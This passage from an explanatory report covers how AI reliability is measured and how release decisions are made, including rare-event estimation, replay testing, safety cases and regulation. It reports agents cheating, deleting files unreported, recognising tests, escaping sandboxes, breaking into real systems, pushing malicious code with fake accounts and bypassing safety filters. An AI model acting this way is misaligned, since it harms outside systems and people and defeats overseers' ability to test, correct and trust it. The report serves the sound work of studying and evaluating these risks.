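| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged 86% on the stricter measure. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because the errors are concentrated in certain prompts. Most users would see a nearly perfect model, but someone whose work kept producing one of those prompts would see it fail repeatedly.

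These failure rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, and many of the prompts include pictures. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The results are better evidence of the gap between succeeding once and succeeding reliably. That gap was at least 7 percentage points for every model in the study when reliability is measured over families of four closely related prompts.

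An average for agents can also combine very different kinds of behaviour. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

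An agent with a cheating rate of 4% across 25 scenarios might cheat occasionally in all of them, or every time in one and never in the others. A company would need the results for each scenario to tell which. In the second case, it could avoid the problem by not giving the agent that kind of task. As with driving scenarios, a rate of 0.8% in the tests does not imply the same rate in a company's everyday work.

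### Flaws that copies share

Millions of people may use copies of the same model at once, and a prompt that defeats one copy will often defeat the rest. Repeated tests can therefore look like more evidence than they are. Suppose a model passes ten million tests, made up of 1,000 tasks run 10,000 times each. If every run is independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10 million. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the repeats add no evidence and the bound is about 3 in 1,000.

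Kelly and colleagues found that, on average, about half of the shortfall on their stricter measure came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest came from prompts it failed on only some runs. Testing new wordings of a puzzle gave more information than repeating the same prompt, because failing one version only weakly predicted failing another.

Asking a second company's model to check an answer may help less than expected. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version produced 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three together produced 11 in 324. Models from different companies evidently share some weaknesses, perhaps because they learn from similar data.

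Shared flaws can also concentrate harm in a short period. Three thousand unrelated failures a day would cause each affected organisation a small problem. A flaw triggered by a rare condition, such as an unusual date, could cause no harm for a year and then a million failures in one day. The yearly average would be about the same, but hospitals or banks that relied on the model would all be disrupted at once and could not cover for one another.

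### New uses and attacks

People can find a new use for an AI model in an afternoon and share it with millions of others, whereas a city's roads change slowly. New tools, news and seasonal events such as school exams also change what people ask. Tests based on past use can therefore quickly become unrepresentative, even if the model stays the same.

Attackers make this worse because they choose their next prompt after seeing how the last one failed. This violates conformal prediction's requirement that past and future cases be exchangeable. Gray Swan (2025) ran a public competition with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave. About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded.

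That 3.4% figure is far too high for ordinary users, who are not trying to break anything, and too low for a determined attacker. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and could then publish the prompt that worked. In a later competition, attackers tried to take control of agents by hiding text in the material the agents read. All 13 models failed at least once across more than 272,000 attacks, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. A developer can measure how much effort an attack takes, but that is not a failure rate over a fixed exposure.

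### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

When a failure is too rare to appear in tests, developers can try to estimate its probability indirectly, as engineers do with simulated crashes. Wu and Hilton did early work on this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using tiny models of one, two and four layers. They picked single tokens (words or parts of words) that a model would produce on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to learn the true probabilities, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

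One approach was importance sampling, which had to find inputs that produced the token. The other, activation extrapolation, can work without finding any. In the main version, researchers recorded the network's internal state on ordinary inputs, split each state into two parts and recombined the parts as if they were independent. In principle, this turns 65,536 recorded states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was generally more accurate, and both approaches beat plain sampling.

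The methods need an exact mathematical description of the inputs, which is available for random strings of tokens but not for what people type. A dangerous answer is also much harder to define than a single token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied multilevel splitting to the internal states of similarly small models. This was usually more accurate than the older extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad. When underestimates were much worse, the older method could do better because its estimates tended to be too high. A developer who fears a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the older method and accept more false alarms.

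#### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied full-size models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model may give different answers to the same query, so a query it refuses in one test might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It shows how close a model is to failing even when no test has produced a failure.

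Their method has four steps:

1. measure the elicitation probability of each query in a small test set;
2. take the ten highest;
3. fit a curve to how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries;
4. extend the curve to the number of queries expected after release.

The curve is

−log p(n) = c × n^(−k),

where p(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds, and c and k are the fitted constants. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect this shape.

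Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ probability of eliciting the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ probability. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, to 2.7 at 10,000 and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the harmful answer about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst of the first 1,000.

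To test the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. However, the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time.

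This forecasting method is useful for deciding which dangers to investigate before release, but the experiments extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most. Going from 1,000 test queries to 10 billion real ones would require a factor of ten million. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same source, so the method cannot anticipate a new kind of attack. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make such forecasts more dependable by training agents so that their rare failures follow a more predictable pattern.

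#### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Measuring a tiny elicitation probability can take thousands of runs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to reduce that number in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal state to make it less safe, collected its answers, and weighted each by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

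They also showed that a single answer to a request says little about a model's safety. Llama-3.1-8B, one of five small models tested on 313 harmful requests, complied with 1.6% of them when it answered each once. When it answered each 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74%. Ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A developer who tests only one wording of each request may therefore miss most of the risk.

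Angell and colleagues could predict the worst cases among 70% of their reworded requests from estimates made on the other 30%. This is a mild test, because the larger group was only about twice the size of the smaller one and came from the same rewording process. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside assessors often lack. The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering.

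### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in use can test its successor on what people actually asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random conversation with the old model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rate of each kind across these replies serves as a forecast, which the researchers compare with the rate in real conversations after release.

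The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. Forecast rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. In the categories where the researchers could also predict from deliberately difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

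For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than simply assuming that each misbehaviour's rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed substantially, and those 11 are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without them, no category's forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The problem therefore looks fixable, but a developer would not have known about the error before release.

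Replaying old conversations reveals little about very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Old conversations also do not show how people will use abilities that only the new model has. The data excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to part of the model's use.

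Outside researchers can use public conversations instead of private ones. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, and found that predictions based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, 95% of predictions from WildChat were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but too rough to check whether a model meets a precise limit.

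### Models that recognise tests

Another advantage of replay is that the prompts look real. This matters because an AI model, unlike a car's brakes, may behave differently if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of conventional tests, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often simple, such as an exam-style question. Replayed conversations were much harder to tell from real ones.

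Some models think unprompted about whether they are being tested, though a model that can recognise a test does not necessarily do so. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was under evaluation in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It remains unclear how much such reasoning changes a model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that the company gave hardly any estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

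If a model can recognise tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour could be far below its rate in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 95% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.1%. If it mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, the rate in use will be 1.9%, or 19 times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 0.1% estimate more precise.

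Developers can estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior by comparing matched cases that differ only in how realistic they look, or by suppressing the model's internal signs of that awareness and rerunning the test. Neither method is conclusive, and suppressing those signs may change more than the model's awareness of the test.

Cheating can also distort test results. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer key may score well on a task it cannot do, so a high score is no longer good evidence of ability. The cheating is still direct evidence of how the model behaves.

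### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 several models made the opposite mistake and treated real people and computers as part of a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In a similar incident in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test (InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026)).

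In a separate incident during AISI's own tests that month, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether such incidents happen because the model believes everyone is simulated and so has no reason to hold back. If so, the incidents might reveal little about ordinary use. The researchers recreated the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. The researchers recommend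 treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this reflects better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The cause matters for release because improvements from better training should carry over to real use, whereas good behaviour that depends on recognising a test would not.

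Testers therefore face a conflict between safety and realism. In October, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but an agent without the internet may find it easier to recognise a test. Williams and colleagues tried to avoid the conflict by having another AI model imitate the responses of websites and other tools. They gave this model a copy of the relevant code, records of past responses and read-only access to some services. When an AI judge compared real sessions with imitated ones, it mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without those aids, it did so only 11.6% of the time. The sessions involved OpenAI employees' programming work, which had unusually good records, and a more capable judge might still notice differences.

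### Where the statistical methods work best

Logs, easily repeated tests and narrow uses can provide much of the basis for measurement that general-purpose AI otherwise lacks. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent decide refund requests of up to £50 and sends everything else to staff. Each request is then a unit of exposure, and the shop's software enforces the operating domain. The shop also has a human benchmark, because its staff have already decided thousands of similar requests.

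The shop could replay 300,000 past requests and have people check the agent's decisions. If they found no serious errors, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the serious error rate at 1 in 100,000. At 1,000 requests a day, that is at most one serious error every 100 days on average, and the agent could lose at most £50 on each. The shop could also run every request several times in different wordings to find the ones the agent handles inconsistently.

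The shop could handle software updates more easily than a robotaxi company can, because it could replay all 300,000 requests overnight and look first at the decisions that had changed. The shop would need a contract that bars the AI company from replacing the model without notice.

The shop would still be vulnerable to fraud, because customers who discover a wording that always wins a refund will use it repeatedly and tell others. Capping refunds per customer and per day would limit the loss even if nobody had predicted the attack. But the evidence would not transfer to another company that let the same model make payments of any size, since that company would receive different requests and have no £50 limit.

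## Deciding whether to release a general-purpose AI system

A developer that releases a model to the public cannot limit it as tightly as the shop limits its refund agent, so the developer needs a safety argument that also covers uses nobody has tested.

Two papers from 2024 adapted the safety case to this problem. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) expect that such a case will often have to cover open-ended use by many people. They also report the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because adequate ones are hard to write and review. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set out the arguments a developer could use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the influence of both papers on the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and on templates AISI researchers have written for particular arguments.

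### The arguments a developer can make

Clymer and colleagues propose that a developer name the outcomes it must prevent, fix a period of use, and argue that the chance of a catastrophe in that period is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. The developer cannot support such a figure by counting periods without a catastrophe, because by the rule of three it would need 3,000 comparable ones. It has to argue from how a catastrophe could happen.

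In an inability argument, developers claim that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Suppose the harm is a break-in at a power company. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists ways to do it and designs easier tasks that any of those ways would require, such as finding a flaw in a small program. Developers then train the model on human demonstrations of these tasks. If the model still fails the tasks, they conclude that it could not carry out the break-in. The conclusion holds no matter who uses the model, but only if the red team thought of roughly the same methods as real attackers would.

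In a control argument, the developer assumes that some users and some copies of the model are trying their best to cause the harm, and claims that safeguards would stop it. The evidence comes from red teams that attack the filters, monitors and access limits.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model will not do the harm even though it could. The developer needs evidence of good behaviour across many kinds of test and a reason to expect the same after release. That reason is hard to supply because a rare input may never come up in testing, and millions of users may search harder for weaknesses than the testers did. The developer must also rule out the possibility that the model is behaving well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought this would probably require fundamental research advances.

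One proposal for more powerful systems is to rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have already earned trust. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the report's misalignment assessment.

### Why inability arguments weaken

An inability argument relies on the model failing at dangerous tasks, so it no longer holds once a better model succeeds at them. This has largely happened in computer security. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*), so a developer can hardly argue that such a model would be useless to a hacker.

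Anthropic relies on control instead. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. When Fable's filters block a request, a less capable model answers it.

In early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic calls the safeguards equally robust. The drop alone cannot confirm that, because it could result from fewer false alarms or from more missed attacks. Testers have to send both versions the same dangerous requests to find out which.

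The inability argument still has some force in biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the system card Anthropic released with the model. Teams used the model to work on hard biology problems, and no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached the next biology threshold, but asks what result would have reached it. Unless that is specified, each model could be a little more capable than the last without any being judged to have reached the threshold.

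Two further problems with testing get worse as models become more capable. Users can build software around a released model that makes it more effective than it was in the tests, and a model that recognises a test could fail it on purpose.

### The rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes settings as low. In one test, the company gave models tasks inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec.

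The fall from 39% is far too large to be luck, even if Anthropic ran only 100 scenarios per model. The difference from Opus 5.5 is not, by itself, evidence that either model behaves better. With 1,000 scenarios each, two equally well-behaved models would typically differ by about 0.8 percentage points, four times the gap observed.

As with difficult driving scenarios, the 3.1% cannot bound the rate in real use, because the testers created the opportunities. It is even less useful for bounding the chance of a catastrophe, because using a stray password is much less serious than the harms the rating covers, and a model might do that without ever causing those harms.

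Some of the improvement could also come from the model recognising tests. If Mythos 5.2 misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 whenever it took a situation to be real, it would have to recognise about 92% of the scenarios as tests to score 3.1%. That is plausible, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model did not necessarily act on this suspicion, but Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

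#### The reasons behind the rating

Anthropic explained its reasoning most fully in the August report, which covered Mythos 5 and other models. The report combines all the main types of argument. On inability, Anthropic claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Its claims about trust include that known misalignment should do little expected harm, and that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed. Its claims about control include that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely" to be averted if such misalignment does exist.

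These phrases cover a wide range of risk. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 0.5% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and safeguards would then fail 20% of the time. The chance of catastrophe from this source would be 0.1%. If the same phrases mean 5% and 50%, the chance is 2.5%, or 25 times as high. A reader cannot tell which estimate Anthropic believes. Putting numbers on the claims would let others see where they disagree, though it would not make the claims more accurate.

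The case for trust rests partly on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, which is mixed. After Mythos 5 broke into an outside system during a test, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing had not warned of misalignment that severe. It could not identify a single cause, though it believes changes to training have reduced the biased reasoning involved.

Monitoring results were better for the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, always to finish a user's task. That could still mean nearly 1,000 cases in ten million responses, and monitoring may have missed others.

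The sandbox result is good evidence that Anthropic fixed much of a known fault. The "low" rating also depends on judgement about faults nobody has found. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating, and says such decisions are ultimately a matter of "vibes".

### Outside assessors

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments. It disagrees most sharply with Anthropic about automated research, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Automated research matters for release decisions because it may improve capabilities faster than anyone can test them.

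In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

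In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but it matters that readers of the public version could not see how close the call was.

METR then measured the speed-up itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On one index of capabilities, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With this much uncertainty, a threshold of two is of little use unless the company also decides in advance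 how to treat estimates that could fall on either side of it. It could, for example, treat the threshold as crossed once the top of the interval exceeds two.

Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic still did not treat the automated-research threshold as crossed in the system card for Mythos 5.2. On 10 November, a day after the release, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

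#### Access and redaction

An assessor's findings are more useful to outsiders if the assessor can see the evidence and publish what it finds. The assessment arrangements in place in late 2026 differ in how much access and freedom to publish they give assessors.

| Assessment | What the assessors could use | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the August misalignment claims | Anthropic's internal report only | Veto it or redact any part |
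| Test of Mythos 5.2 before release | The model, through its programming interface, and some company information | Review and edit the summary |
| Study of research speed-up at Anthropic | Interviews and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information |
| METR staff at Anthropic, announced in October | Employee-like access for six people | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| Four organisations at OpenAI, announced in November | Access within a scope agreed with each | Redact confidential information and request delays |

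A developer's right to redact a review does not always change the result. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR (2026) observed Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, and approved the final text after Anthropic had a chance to edit it.

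By contrast, METR's study of research speed-up, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That worry is sensible if fast progress is itself the danger, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR admits could support several interpretations.

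METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and describe what kind of evidence was missing. Cruise's regulators had no such notice about the dragged pedestrian. The newer agreement limits Anthropic to narrow redactions, although its value will depend on how the company interprets "narrow". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. OpenAI's right to request publication delays matters most before a release, when a finding published a month late can no longer affect the decision.

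A regulator could see the redacted evidence in confidence and check the assessor's reading of it, if the law gave it that role.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. The code of practice of July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act's duties apply either way.

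The code's safety chapter requires a developer to decide for itself what risk is acceptable and to justify that decision. The developer must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model. The code also requires independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

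California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and when they release a new frontier model they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

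Both regimes contain numbers, but neither sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. A company that accepted a 1% chance of disaster in its framework and one that accepted 0.001% could both comply with SB 53, provided each published its framework and followed it. The EU does give an indicative death rate for driverless vehicles.

In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can now challenge a developer's judgment of what risk is acceptable, not just receive it. However, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month.

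A law can reasonably leave out a numerical limit on risk when nobody can measure that risk, since a limit of 0.1% might only encourage companies to produce estimates of 0.09%. But a regulator could require each company to state its own limit and the estimate it compared with that limit. Companies would then have to explain what they mean when they describe a risk as low.

### Limits that depend on safeguards

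On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

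Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared, because otherwise a cautious company falls behind. They say that after an agent escaped a sandbox in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

One suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, and a better predictor has a lower score. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and improves smoothly, so companies could see a limit approaching.

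Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at hacking or programming without improving how well it predicts text. A company close to the limit could also keep text similar to the test's out of its training data, which would worsen its score without making the model much less capable.

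Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity alone, but they don't refute the central idea. Whatever measure of capability the companies choose, they also need a way to measure their safeguards. For monitoring, they could plant 300 examples of misbehaviour and require the monitors to catch all of them. By the rule of three, that would show with 95% confidence that the monitors miss fewer than 1% of such cases, but not that they would catch kinds of misbehaviour nobody thought to plant.

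On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The wait gives testers time to find problems, but without a standard the model must meet, Anthropic can start using it this way after 14 days whatever they find.

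### Releasing a system for one task

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by releasing a system for a single task. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. A doctor has already prescribed the medicine once, so the system only has to decide whether the patient should continue taking it.

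Under the announced plan, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may act alone in that class. If they find no serious error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of

3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%,

or about one serious error in 83 renewals. One error among the 250 would raise the bound to 1.9%. A system that made a serious error in one renewal out of 200 would still have a 29% chance of a clean record. If the doctors noticed only half of all serious errors, the bound after a clean record would double to 2.4%.

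Pooling ten classes with clean records would give 2,500 renewals and lower the bound on the average error rate to 0.12%, if later renewals came from those classes in the same proportions. But the bound for any one class would stay at 1.2%. The system might handle nine classes perfectly and repeatedly overlook a kidney test that matters only for the tenth.

The 250 reviews can show that a system often makes mistakes, but not that it is as reliable as a careful doctor. Whether they are enough depends on how much harm an error could do. Renewing a skin cream for one month too many rarely hurts anyone, but renewing a blood thinner for someone who has started to bleed could kill them. Refusals can also do harm, because a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may have a stroke. A state could set the number of reviews for each class by the severity of its worst likely error. To lower the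 bound to one serious error in 10,000 renewals, doctors would have to review 30,000 without finding any.

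## Requiring evidence when a failure cannot be undone

If Utah's system renews the wrong medicine, a doctor can correct the mistake and the state can suspend the pilot. Driverless cars suit staged release for the same reason. A crash harms only the people in and around a few vehicles, and somebody nearly always notices it. The company or the regulator can then change the software or withdraw the cars, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits.

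A fatal robotaxi crash is irreversible for the person killed, but other people can still investigate it and prevent the next one. The United States has tens of thousands of road deaths a year and can still make its roads safer. But a pandemic that killed nearly everyone, or an AI system that seized control of the institutions that might have shut it down, would leave no regulator able to learn from the failure and write a better rule.

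### When the safety argument may be wrong

Nobody can measure how often an activity ends civilisation, so a claim that it won't has to rest on an argument. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

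P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. Refining the report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would therefore make almost no difference.

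Serious scientific and engineering arguments sometimes turn out to be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model neglected lithium-7's contribution. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. As a rough guide to how often such flaws occur, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do. Safety reviews may be more careful than the average medical paper, but retraction rates can also understate how common serious errors are, because some flawed papers are never retracted.

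The objection that a flaw could just as easily mean a lower true risk is correct for an estimate of 50%, but an estimate of one in a billion can be far too low and only very slightly too high. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take the report's figure at face value, the estimate would be about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

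The hardest number to justify is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. A flaw in the argument is not evidence of danger, because something would still have to cause the catastrophe.

### The collider safety reviews

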